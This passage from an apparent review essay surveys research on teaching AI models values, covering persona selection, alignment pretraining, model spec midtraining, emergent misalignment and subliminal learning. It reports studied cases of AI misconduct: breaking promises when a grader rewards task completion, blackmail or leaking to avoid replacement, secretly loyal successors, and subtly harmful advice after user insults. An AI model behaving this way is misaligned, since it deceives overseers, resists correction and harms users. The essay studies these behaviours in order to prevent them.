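$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leaders do not}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{leaders want } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

The gap is positive when a model follows its grader's preferences over its developers', negative when it does the reverse, and zero when its behavior doesn't depend on either's preferences.

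In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one. A developer who saw only that condition would have judged the late version more honest, but its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify records. The gap also grew on average over 14 programming evaluations, where the documents concerned trivial style choices, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.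 Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed little.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader and the leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it was trained to please. They also tested an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

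This kind of learning is hard to remove by further training. If developers penalise a broken promise, a model that aims for its grader's approval can learn that this grader now dislikes broken promises, which improves its conduct without changing its aim. This resembles learning the driving rule "stop at red lights when somebody might see", which fits every daytime recording.

The result does not show that the later training of released models fails, because these versions of o3 had not gone through that training. It also does not refute Jagadeesh and colleagues, whose model cheated less on programming tasks and improved on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real use. But those evaluations also had graders, and a model that had learned a general lesson about what graders reward could pass many of them. The contrastive test would check for this more directly if it were applied to their model with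 documents about a grader that no longer rewarded honesty.

### Who chooses the set and what it leaves open

A small set gives a few people much influence over a model that many others will use. Solaiman and Dennison wrote their positions from the perspective of American and international human rights law, which they felt able to represent, and they warn that these positions will not suit every culture. They argue that no single body should decide how models should behave everywhere. Since 80 answers take little work to write, other groups could write their own, but someone would still have to speak for each group, and that person might leave out its minorities.

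In the more recent work, fewer people have chosen the values. Anthropic wrote the constitution behind the advice on dilemmas, and OpenAI's researchers selected the fifteen traits from recurring concerns in alignment research. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that choosing values for advanced systems calls for public deliberation and democratic input. They add that training that makes good traits hard to remove could also make bad ones hard to remove, so a mistake in the choice would be harder to correct.

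A single example can teach a model a view about how much an AI should decide. In the answer about the power grid, the assistant leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid. A utility whose defences are losing to automated attacks might reasonably prefer a recommended figure, and could write a trusted set in which the assistant gives one. Both sets would teach honesty and concern for the public, but only the second would teach the model to recommend thresholds to engineers.

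Most conflicts between norms never appear in the trusted set. Eighty answers of at most 340 words total fewer than 28,000 words, too few to rank honesty against loyalty, or privacy against safety, in every situation where they conflict. The model fills some of the gaps from principles and reasons, which is probably why advice on other people's dilemmas affected what Claude did in its own. It fills others from pretraining, as Claude 4 did when it first encountered tools.

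A model can also learn the endorsed values as facts about a character without fully adopting them. After training on the constitution, Claude models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues still found this difference in Claude Opus 4.5, and adding high-quality examples of answers that follow the constitution did not remove it.

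## Teaching values during pretraining instead of after it

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the view that a language model learns many *personas*, which are characters with lasting traits and values, and then speaks as one of them. This would make the different answers about "Claude" and "you" easier to explain. To continue a story in which David writes a lukewarm reference for a former colleague because he wants the same job, a model has to represent what David wants. Pretraining teaches it to do this for real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one persona, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

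### What a small trusted set can select

The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about the assistant's character. A persona becomes more probable if it would have been likely to give the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. In symbols,

$$P(\text{persona}\mid\text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(\text{persona})\,\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{persona}).$$

The first factor comes from pretraining and the others come from the trusted set. Real training follows this rule only loosely, but the rule shows why a few examples can have a large effect. Suppose an honest persona starts out 10,000 times less probable than a rude one, and is four times as likely as the rude one to give each trusted answer. Ten answers multiply the odds by about a million, making the honest persona about 105 times as probable as the rude one.

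The same rule limits what a trusted set can do. Two personas might be equally polite and honest in conversation, though one would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. If stories about threatened machines have made the blackmailer six times as probable as the other, a thousand polite conversations won't change that ratio, because both personas are equally likely to write them. Developers could add examples in which the two would act differently. They could also change the pretraining text so that the better persona is already more probable before training on the trusted set.

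This account gives some reason to hope that skill can be separated from values. All the personas run on one network, so what a model learns from a fraudster's emails should remain available when it enacts an honest assistant. But it also implies that selecting one trait also brings in whatever usually accompanies that trait in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then claimed that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century.

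In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles each and compared each model's internal activity across the roles. The main difference between roles formed an axis with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. In the one model with a public pretrained version, the main differences were nearly the same before and after later training, so the model had apparently learned them from the pretraining corpus. The assistant could also drift out of character, particularly when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed it about its own nature, so selecting one persona evidently leaves the others in place.

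Much of the evidence for the persona account came before anyone had stated the account formally. A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. For example, models that learn to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in general, supposedly because malicious people write such code. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the account. An author replied that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, which suggests malice more than carelessness, and that the account could not easily have explained the opposite result for the bird names. The commenter largely accepted the second point. Experiments that change the pretraining text and then measure the assistant are a better test, because the account predicts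 their results in advance.

Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a system's behaviour the assistant persona explains. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained version usually gave both about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could also produce goals that belong to no persona, in which case good characters in the pretraining text would offer less protection.

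### Adding stories about AI systems that behave well

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, which took out about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

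The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The bad action always gives the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one scenario, the AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any fine-tuning.

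| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the AI in a good document often considers the bad action before rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in such situations. The result on the textbook questions shows that the model didn't simply memorise answers, although those questions have the same format and cover similar themes. The test is also narrow, because a choice between two options shows what the model expects an AI assistant to do. That is close to the starting probability in the persona account, but far from a measure of how the model would act in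 a real task.

#### After fine-tuning

All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and the same preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The effect of about 1% of the pretraining text had persisted through fine-tuning.

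The comparison is somewhat biased towards pretraining, because most of those safety examples concerned users asking for harmful material, while the test measured deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. A trusted set aimed at the right situations might have closed much of the gap, as the three million tokens of advice on dilemmas did for Claude.

The model with added bad examples ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text, though still worse than the one with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can suppress a kind of behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly, the same explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for toxic forum posts. Timing seems to matter, because bad examples that came only near the end of pretraining could leave a model worse even after fine-tuning.

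Models pretrained with good examples were somewhat less capable. Average accuracy on seven capability tests was 49% with ordinary text, 45% with good examples throughout pretraining and 47% with good examples only near the end. Tice and colleagues consider this loss minimal, but with good examples throughout, accuracy fell by 11 points on both easy science and everyday physics questions. They trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

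#### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same number of tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training. Their capabilities did not differ noticeably.

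On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the good documents helped and the bad ones hurt, though by less than in the original experiment. In conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models acted as agents with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

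This is a problem for the persona account. If good documents work by making a good character more probable, then bad documents should make it less probable, yet they often helped just as much. OpenAI suggests that both kinds mainly made questions of AI conduct more salient to the model. Alternatively, the later training may not have connected the characters in the documents to the assistant, since it covered only reasoning and technical skill.

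### Writing the assistant into the corpus

Minder and colleagues try to make that connection in Synthetic Persona Pretraining. Their pretraining data includes text in the assistant's own voice as well as descriptions of AI systems. A constitution of 35 articles defines the assistant's values, including those on honesty, harm and the use of power. A language model reads a document up to a random point and writes a first-person comment on it, averaging 53 tokens, guided by the constitution. The same special marker precedes each comment and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation.

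The document continues unchanged after the comment. During training, the model can't use the comment to predict the later text, so it learns to predict the original document as if the comment weren't there. A fraudster's email therefore stays in the corpus in full, and the model can learn its persuasive technique, while the comment shows what the assistant thinks of fraud.

The comments went into 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of this text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. The other half was a random sample of harmless text, included so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful material. The comments made up 0.55% of the training tokens, but generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the larger model.

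The classifier was very imprecise. When Claude Opus 4.6 re-examined 975 documents with the highest harm score, it confirmed the score for 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign. This did little damage to the comments, since commenting on harmless text does no harm. But it weakens the earlier finding that filtering left the model's leading values unchanged, because much of what the filter excluded was not harmful.

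#### Early and late comments

Besides the plain and filtered models, three versions trained on comments. The *early* version saw them throughout pretraining, while the *late* version saw them only in a final stage, when it went through the commented documents again and learned to predict only the comments. A combined version did both. The early and late versions learned to predict the same text, so any difference between them should come from the order of that text. All the models were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the persona's voice.

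Minder and colleagues measured values with questions about the constitution and with moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. It can report them, or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. They also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The table shows how much better the early version did than the late one.

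| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting jailbreaks | None (late equal or slightly better) | None (late equal or slightly better) |

On the dilemmas, the larger early model was also 18 points ahead of the plain model, so the late comments had brought no improvement. The early advantage grew with scale, which is encouraging for the method, but this finding is based on two model sizes with one run each, and the larger model also had more data.

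The scores come from the probabilities that a model gives to each option. When asked the constitution questions directly, the small models chose whichever option came first about 95% of the time, so Minder and colleagues showed the options in every position and added up the probabilities. For the dilemmas, they checked the existing labels of risky behaviour, found only 42.8% clearly correct, and used only those. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results still concern preferences between written options, and no model had to act on its choice.

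#### Connecting the persona to the assistant

Fine-tuning has to attach the persona from the corpus to the assistant that users talk to, a step that Minder and colleagues call *persona binding*. To test it, they fine-tuned on the same prompts with the original answers, which lacked the persona's voice, and the early version lost its advantage on the dilemmas. Matching the persona's voice mattered much less for the constitution questions and for jailbreaks. This method therefore still needs a trusted set at the end of training, with answers in the persona's voice.

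The fine-tuning does not have to cover everything the character values. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited the missing article in relevant conversations, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the plain model never did. The comments also had to be in the first person. Third-person comments, tested at the smaller scale, gave results close to the plain model's on the constitution questions.

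The values lasted better than the refusals. When Minder and colleagues altered the models' weights to suppress refusals, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, but the early version still made better choices than the others in the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened every model's values, though the early version stayed ahead. This training also raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry ones restored the values and brought that rate back to about 2%.

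Minder and colleagues conclude that later training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their experiments are too narrow to support this, because they tried only supervised fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved model behavior across many domains by changing 5% of a reinforcement learning mixture. That training may have strengthened a persona the model already had, but developers could still get the benefit without changing the pretraining text.

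### Explaining the examples before showing them

A trusted set often fits several sets of values, just as the lawful driver's daytime recordings fit two different rules about red lights. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss its *model spec*, a document describing how developers want the model to behave and, in some cases, why. They then fine-tune the model on examples of good conduct as usual.

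In their simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues used trusted examples of an assistant preferring some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A person might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

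The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but were not fine-tuned on cheese showed these values less strongly. So the same demonstrations taught different values, depending on the explanation the model had read beforehand. The designers used ordinary prose, rather than a written reward, to supply the assumption that behaviour alone cannot provide.

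#### Agents facing replacement

The more serious test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, so the test situation was new to the models. The table gives average rates of misconduct.

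| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to this result alone. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a given rate of misconduct. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many, or a tenth as many when the conversations included reasoning. But with the largest set of conversations with reasoning, up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. The documents are therefore most useful when trusted examples are scarce, at least on a test this easy to saturate.

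These figures do not measure skill. De la Fuente and Conmy found that a version of Qwen3-32B lost skill after it was fine-tuned on answers about this same philosophy.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules, matching the second in length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

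Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The researchers trained it on documents about Gemini's supposed traits and then on conversations that displayed them. They report that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

### Whether the end of pretraining is too late

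Tice and colleagues also moved their documents to the end of training. They gave one model the good examples only in midtraining, the last 9% of its training, and another only in a short extra stage that made up the last 1%. Each got about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model with good examples throughout. Before fine-tuning, the late documents had the larger effect. After fine-tuning, the model with good examples throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that got them only in the last 1%. They conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding the documents late, without pretraining a new model.

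Minder and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about values and a similar one about jailbreaks. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) offer a third comparison in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They first trained their models only on safe text. From a chosen point onwards, they added harmful material, some of it rewritten to explain the danger and some turned into examples of refusal. In the main experiments, they also flagged harmful passages with a marker.

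| | Stories about AI systems | First-person comments | Rewritten harmful text and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 500 billion | 600 billion |
| Late start | Last 9% or 1% | Final stage | After 20% or 60% |
| Amount of added text in the late version | About a tenth | The same | Less, the later the start |
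| Main measure | Choices in scenarios like those in the stories | Choices in unrelated dilemmas, and jailbreaks | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Result of starting late | Nearly as good after fine-tuning | No help with dilemmas, as good or better on jailbreaks | Often safer than starting at once |

Sam and colleagues found that the best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the safest models. When a search procedure discarded any continuation likely to lead to the harm marker, starting at the beginning was best. It also produced fewer refusals of harmless requests and no loss of capability. But models that started later had less altered text to learn from, so these results mix the effects of timing and quantity.

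Model size probably does not explain the disagreement between Tice and Minder. In the experiments with comments, an early start became more valuable as models and data grew. If that held generally, Tice and colleagues should have seen a large advantage for early documents, because their model was more than twice as big. The amount of late data does not explain the disagreement either, since there were about 2.7 billion tokens of late comments and only half a billion of late stories.

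A better explanation is how closely the training documents resemble the test questions. In the stories, AI systems face choices much like those in the questions, so a model can do well by learning a fact about how AI systems behave, and models can learn facts late in training. The comments don't discuss the dilemmas, so the model has to extend its values to a new kind of problem. OpenAI's results support this explanation, because late documents affected the questions closest to them and had little consistent effect elsewhere. If this explanation is correct, Tice and colleagues are right that late stories provide most of the benefit on their own test, but the finding may not apply to less familiar situations.

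Fine-tuning may also have hidden an advantage of early stories. The early comments changed choices in the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the persona. Tice and colleagues used standard conversations unrelated to their stories, so any deeper effect of the early stories might not have carried over to the assistant. Repeating their experiment with conversations that match the stories would test this.

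Even so, late training can change more than familiar answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues used only models that had finished pretraining, and training them on documents and short conversations changed how they acted as agents with tools. Their models were about ten times the size of Minder's, and their documents discussed self-preservation, the motive behind the misconduct in the test. Either difference could explain the success. They didn't train a version with early documents, so nobody knows whether starting earlier would have worked even better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes adding documents about compassion to a pretrained Llama model, notes that late documents may have more influence because the model learned them last, or less than the same documents would have had throughout pretraining.

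The evidence on jailbreak resistance is more consistent. Refusing is a fairly narrow habit, and Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the comments strengthens it. That would also explain why the chemistry lessons weakened it so quickly.

Developers can teach values both early and late in training. The combined version in Minder's experiments shared the early version's advantage on values and the late version's resistance to jailbreaks. However, developers who start with the first token must settle the constitution before they can see how the finished model applies it. If they find a mistake in late documents, they can rewrite them and repeat a short stage of training, but correcting early documents requires repeating pretraining. Pretraining took about 20,000 processor-hours for each of Tice's models and would take far more for a leading commercial model.

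## How a skilled demonstrator's values reach the model with the skill

Developers can write stories and comments to teach values on purpose, but text chosen only for its skill can also change a model's values. A car that learns from the fast driver and then jumps red lights has simply copied the recordings. It would be more worrying if training made the car behave like a reckless driver in general, so that it also began to tailgate cyclists, which the fast driver never did in the recordings. Language models sometimes generalise in this way.

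### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. A model trained this way starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*. They found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

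They also trained models on almost the same code, but with requests that asked for it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. A saboteur and a computer security teacher can write the same faulty program, and only the request distinguishes them. The misalignment therefore seems to come from the intention the example implies, rather than from the code.

Nadaf repeated this comparison on an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The first training step on insecure code moved the model's probabilities further towards misaligned answers than the first step on identical code with the educational framing. The difference was consistent but small, at about 7% of the movement the two steps shared. After 375 steps, it no longer showed in the model's written answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training without the framing, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after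 training with it. A stated purpose may therefore not protect every model.

Other kinds of bad work have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, whichever field they came from, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

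The effect can occur without a demonstrator. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned too. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect the training drew on something the model already represented.

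They also mixed wrong answers with correct ones while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took three quarters. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

### The characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Rathi and Radford found medical tokens, to break this activity into 2.1 million features. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average strength of feature $i$ on a set of test questions. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning on bad data had strengthened them,

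$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{before}},$$

and then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 by adding a multiple of its direction $v_i$ to the internal activity $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v_i.$$

This step matters because a feature could grow stronger during training without affecting the answers. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

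They call the most powerful one the *toxic persona* feature. In ordinary text it is most active when morally dubious characters speak, and in chat logs it is active when a user asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the others correspond to sarcasm.

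Their explanation agrees with the persona selection model. A malicious character that the model learned in pretraining makes each wrong answer in the new data more probable, so training on those answers strengthens that character. The model then also answers questions about robbing banks as that character would.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In Gemma 3, the largest of the four, strengthening one feature for a harmful character raised the rate to 62% without any bad training data. Training on the bad advice also weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity, so the model apparently loses part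 of its assistant character as it gains part of a harmful one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports that re-activating weakened features can restore good behaviour.

Nadaf tested whether such a character exists before a model is trained on bad data. Before that training, the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in internal activity came from it. The directions found this way in four unrelated fields overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in that data. All of these results come from one model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether explanations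 of this kind generalise, because they depend heavily on particular training datasets.

The demonstrators in these experiments are also poor examples of skill. They write broken code and give dangerous advice, so a developer who checked their work would reject it. A demonstrator who does the job well and misbehaves only in certain circumstances is harder to catch.

### Traits from helpful people in stories

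*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with demonstrators of this second kind. The researchers had a language model write stories of 500 to 1,000 words, with only human characters, in which one person asks another for help. In most of the stories, both people stay polite and the helper gives good advice. In the *sabotage* stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

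The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, each on a set of 6,000 stories presented as replies to a user's request for a story. They then tested each copy as an ordinary assistant. Another model played a user who wanted advice in one of twelve scenarios that never occurred in the stories. Each copy had 720 conversations in which the user stayed polite and 720 in which the user insulted the assistant midway.

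| Training of GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice after an insult |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless stories and 100 sabotage stories | 0% | 16% |

The rate after an insult was even higher with 2,000 sabotage stories. In one conversation, the assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user was rude, it recommended bypassing the breaker. A developer who tested the model only with polite users would have found nothing wrong.

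Kimi-K2.6, an open model, showed a similar pattern, but it sometimes gave harmful advice after an insult even without any sabotage stories, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice. To check that GPT-4.1 was not doing the same, the researchers repeated its test with fixed user messages instead of an improvising user, and again found that the harmful advice depended on the sabotage stories.

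The characters also passed on preferences they never stated. In another set of stories, the helper gives good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional problems, but the narration hints at which the helper enjoys. For example, one character's fingers find the keyboard at once, while another's pause mid-keystroke. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference openly. After fine-tuning Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind, they asked it to choose between tasks.

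| Stories in training | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Helpers show no preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no logic puzzles or requests for comforting books and films, so the model had learned something broader than a liking for spreadsheets. A filter for harmful advice or bad opinions would remove nothing from these stories, because everything the helpers say is useful and correct.

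### Why the assistant copies helpful characters most

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers gave two types of character different harmless habits. In response to the same trigger, such as the words "don't do that", helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. Each training set had 4,000 stories about each type. The researchers also trained models with the habits swapped, in case one is easier to learn. If the assistant then talks about bees in an ordinary conversation, it probably learned to from the characters who did.

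| Characters in the stories | Assistant adopts the first type's habit | Assistant adopts the second type's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Giving help or asking for it | about 30% | about 20% |
| From an elite or a less prestigious university | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The assistant adopts traits more often from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the *affinity effect*. A prompt that made the assistant dismissive brought out the dismissive characters' habit instead, so the models had learned both habits. Fine-tuning therefore seems to attach a new habit to a type of person. The persona selection model does not obviously predict this, since few people in the pretraining text can have had a habit of mentioning bees when someone says "don't".

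In the university comparison, the two sets of stories differed only in the university name on objects such as mugs and diplomas. The names were irrelevant to the plot, though they appeared five to eight times in each short story, far more than in natural writing. The stories affected the model's opinions as well as its habits. GPT-4.1 favored putting future generations first in 54.8% of its free-form answers when the characters from elite universities argued for that view, and in 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random. The assistant may resemble graduates of these universities only because it is expert in many subjects, or its training may have given it that self-image because the self-image improved its performance.

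The affinity effect makes it risky to choose demonstrators for being knowledgeable, patient and polite, because these qualities make them resemble the assistant. An openly unpleasant expert would probably pass on less. In one comparison, the assistant learned less from a character who seemed helpful but gave subtly harmful advice than from a truly helpful one. So constant bad conduct weakens a demonstrator's influence, even if they seem friendly. A person who behaves well nearly all the time and breaks a norm only in particular circumstances should keep most of that influence. The fast driver is such a person if they are careful and courteous everywhere except at empty junctions.

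This is partly an inference, because the habits in these comparisons were harmless. The sabotage stories gave a harmful trait to an otherwise kind and competent helper, but that experiment did not compare the helper with other types of character.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader could at least find the sabotage in the stories. In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it.

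In the procedure described by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every output that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a *student* on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same original model without the instruction. After fine-tuning, it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. They also studied the transfer of misalignment, and used code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

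van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the basic result but found it uneven. It was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers after training on lists from a teacher that loved him, compared with 0.06% after training on lists from an ordinary teacher. A simple classifier could hardly tell one teacher's lists from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

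They also replaced the numbers with chess moves, to get closer to teaching a real skill. The trait still passed to the students, though generally less strongly. But even without special instructions, the models rarely produced a fully legal sequence of moves, so the students were not learning to play chess well.

#### Adapter size, prompts and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA adapters, which most of these experiments use. With an adapter's correction, a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

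$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The *rank* $r$ sets the adapter's size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000. In their experiments with 10,000 lists, the preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both were weaker at higher and lower ranks. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

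The transfer also depended on the prompt. One student was trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. It named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same instruction, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9%. In similar tests with cats and eagles, most of the effect came from the adapter's changes at the word "Qwen". Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way for traits to pass between models.

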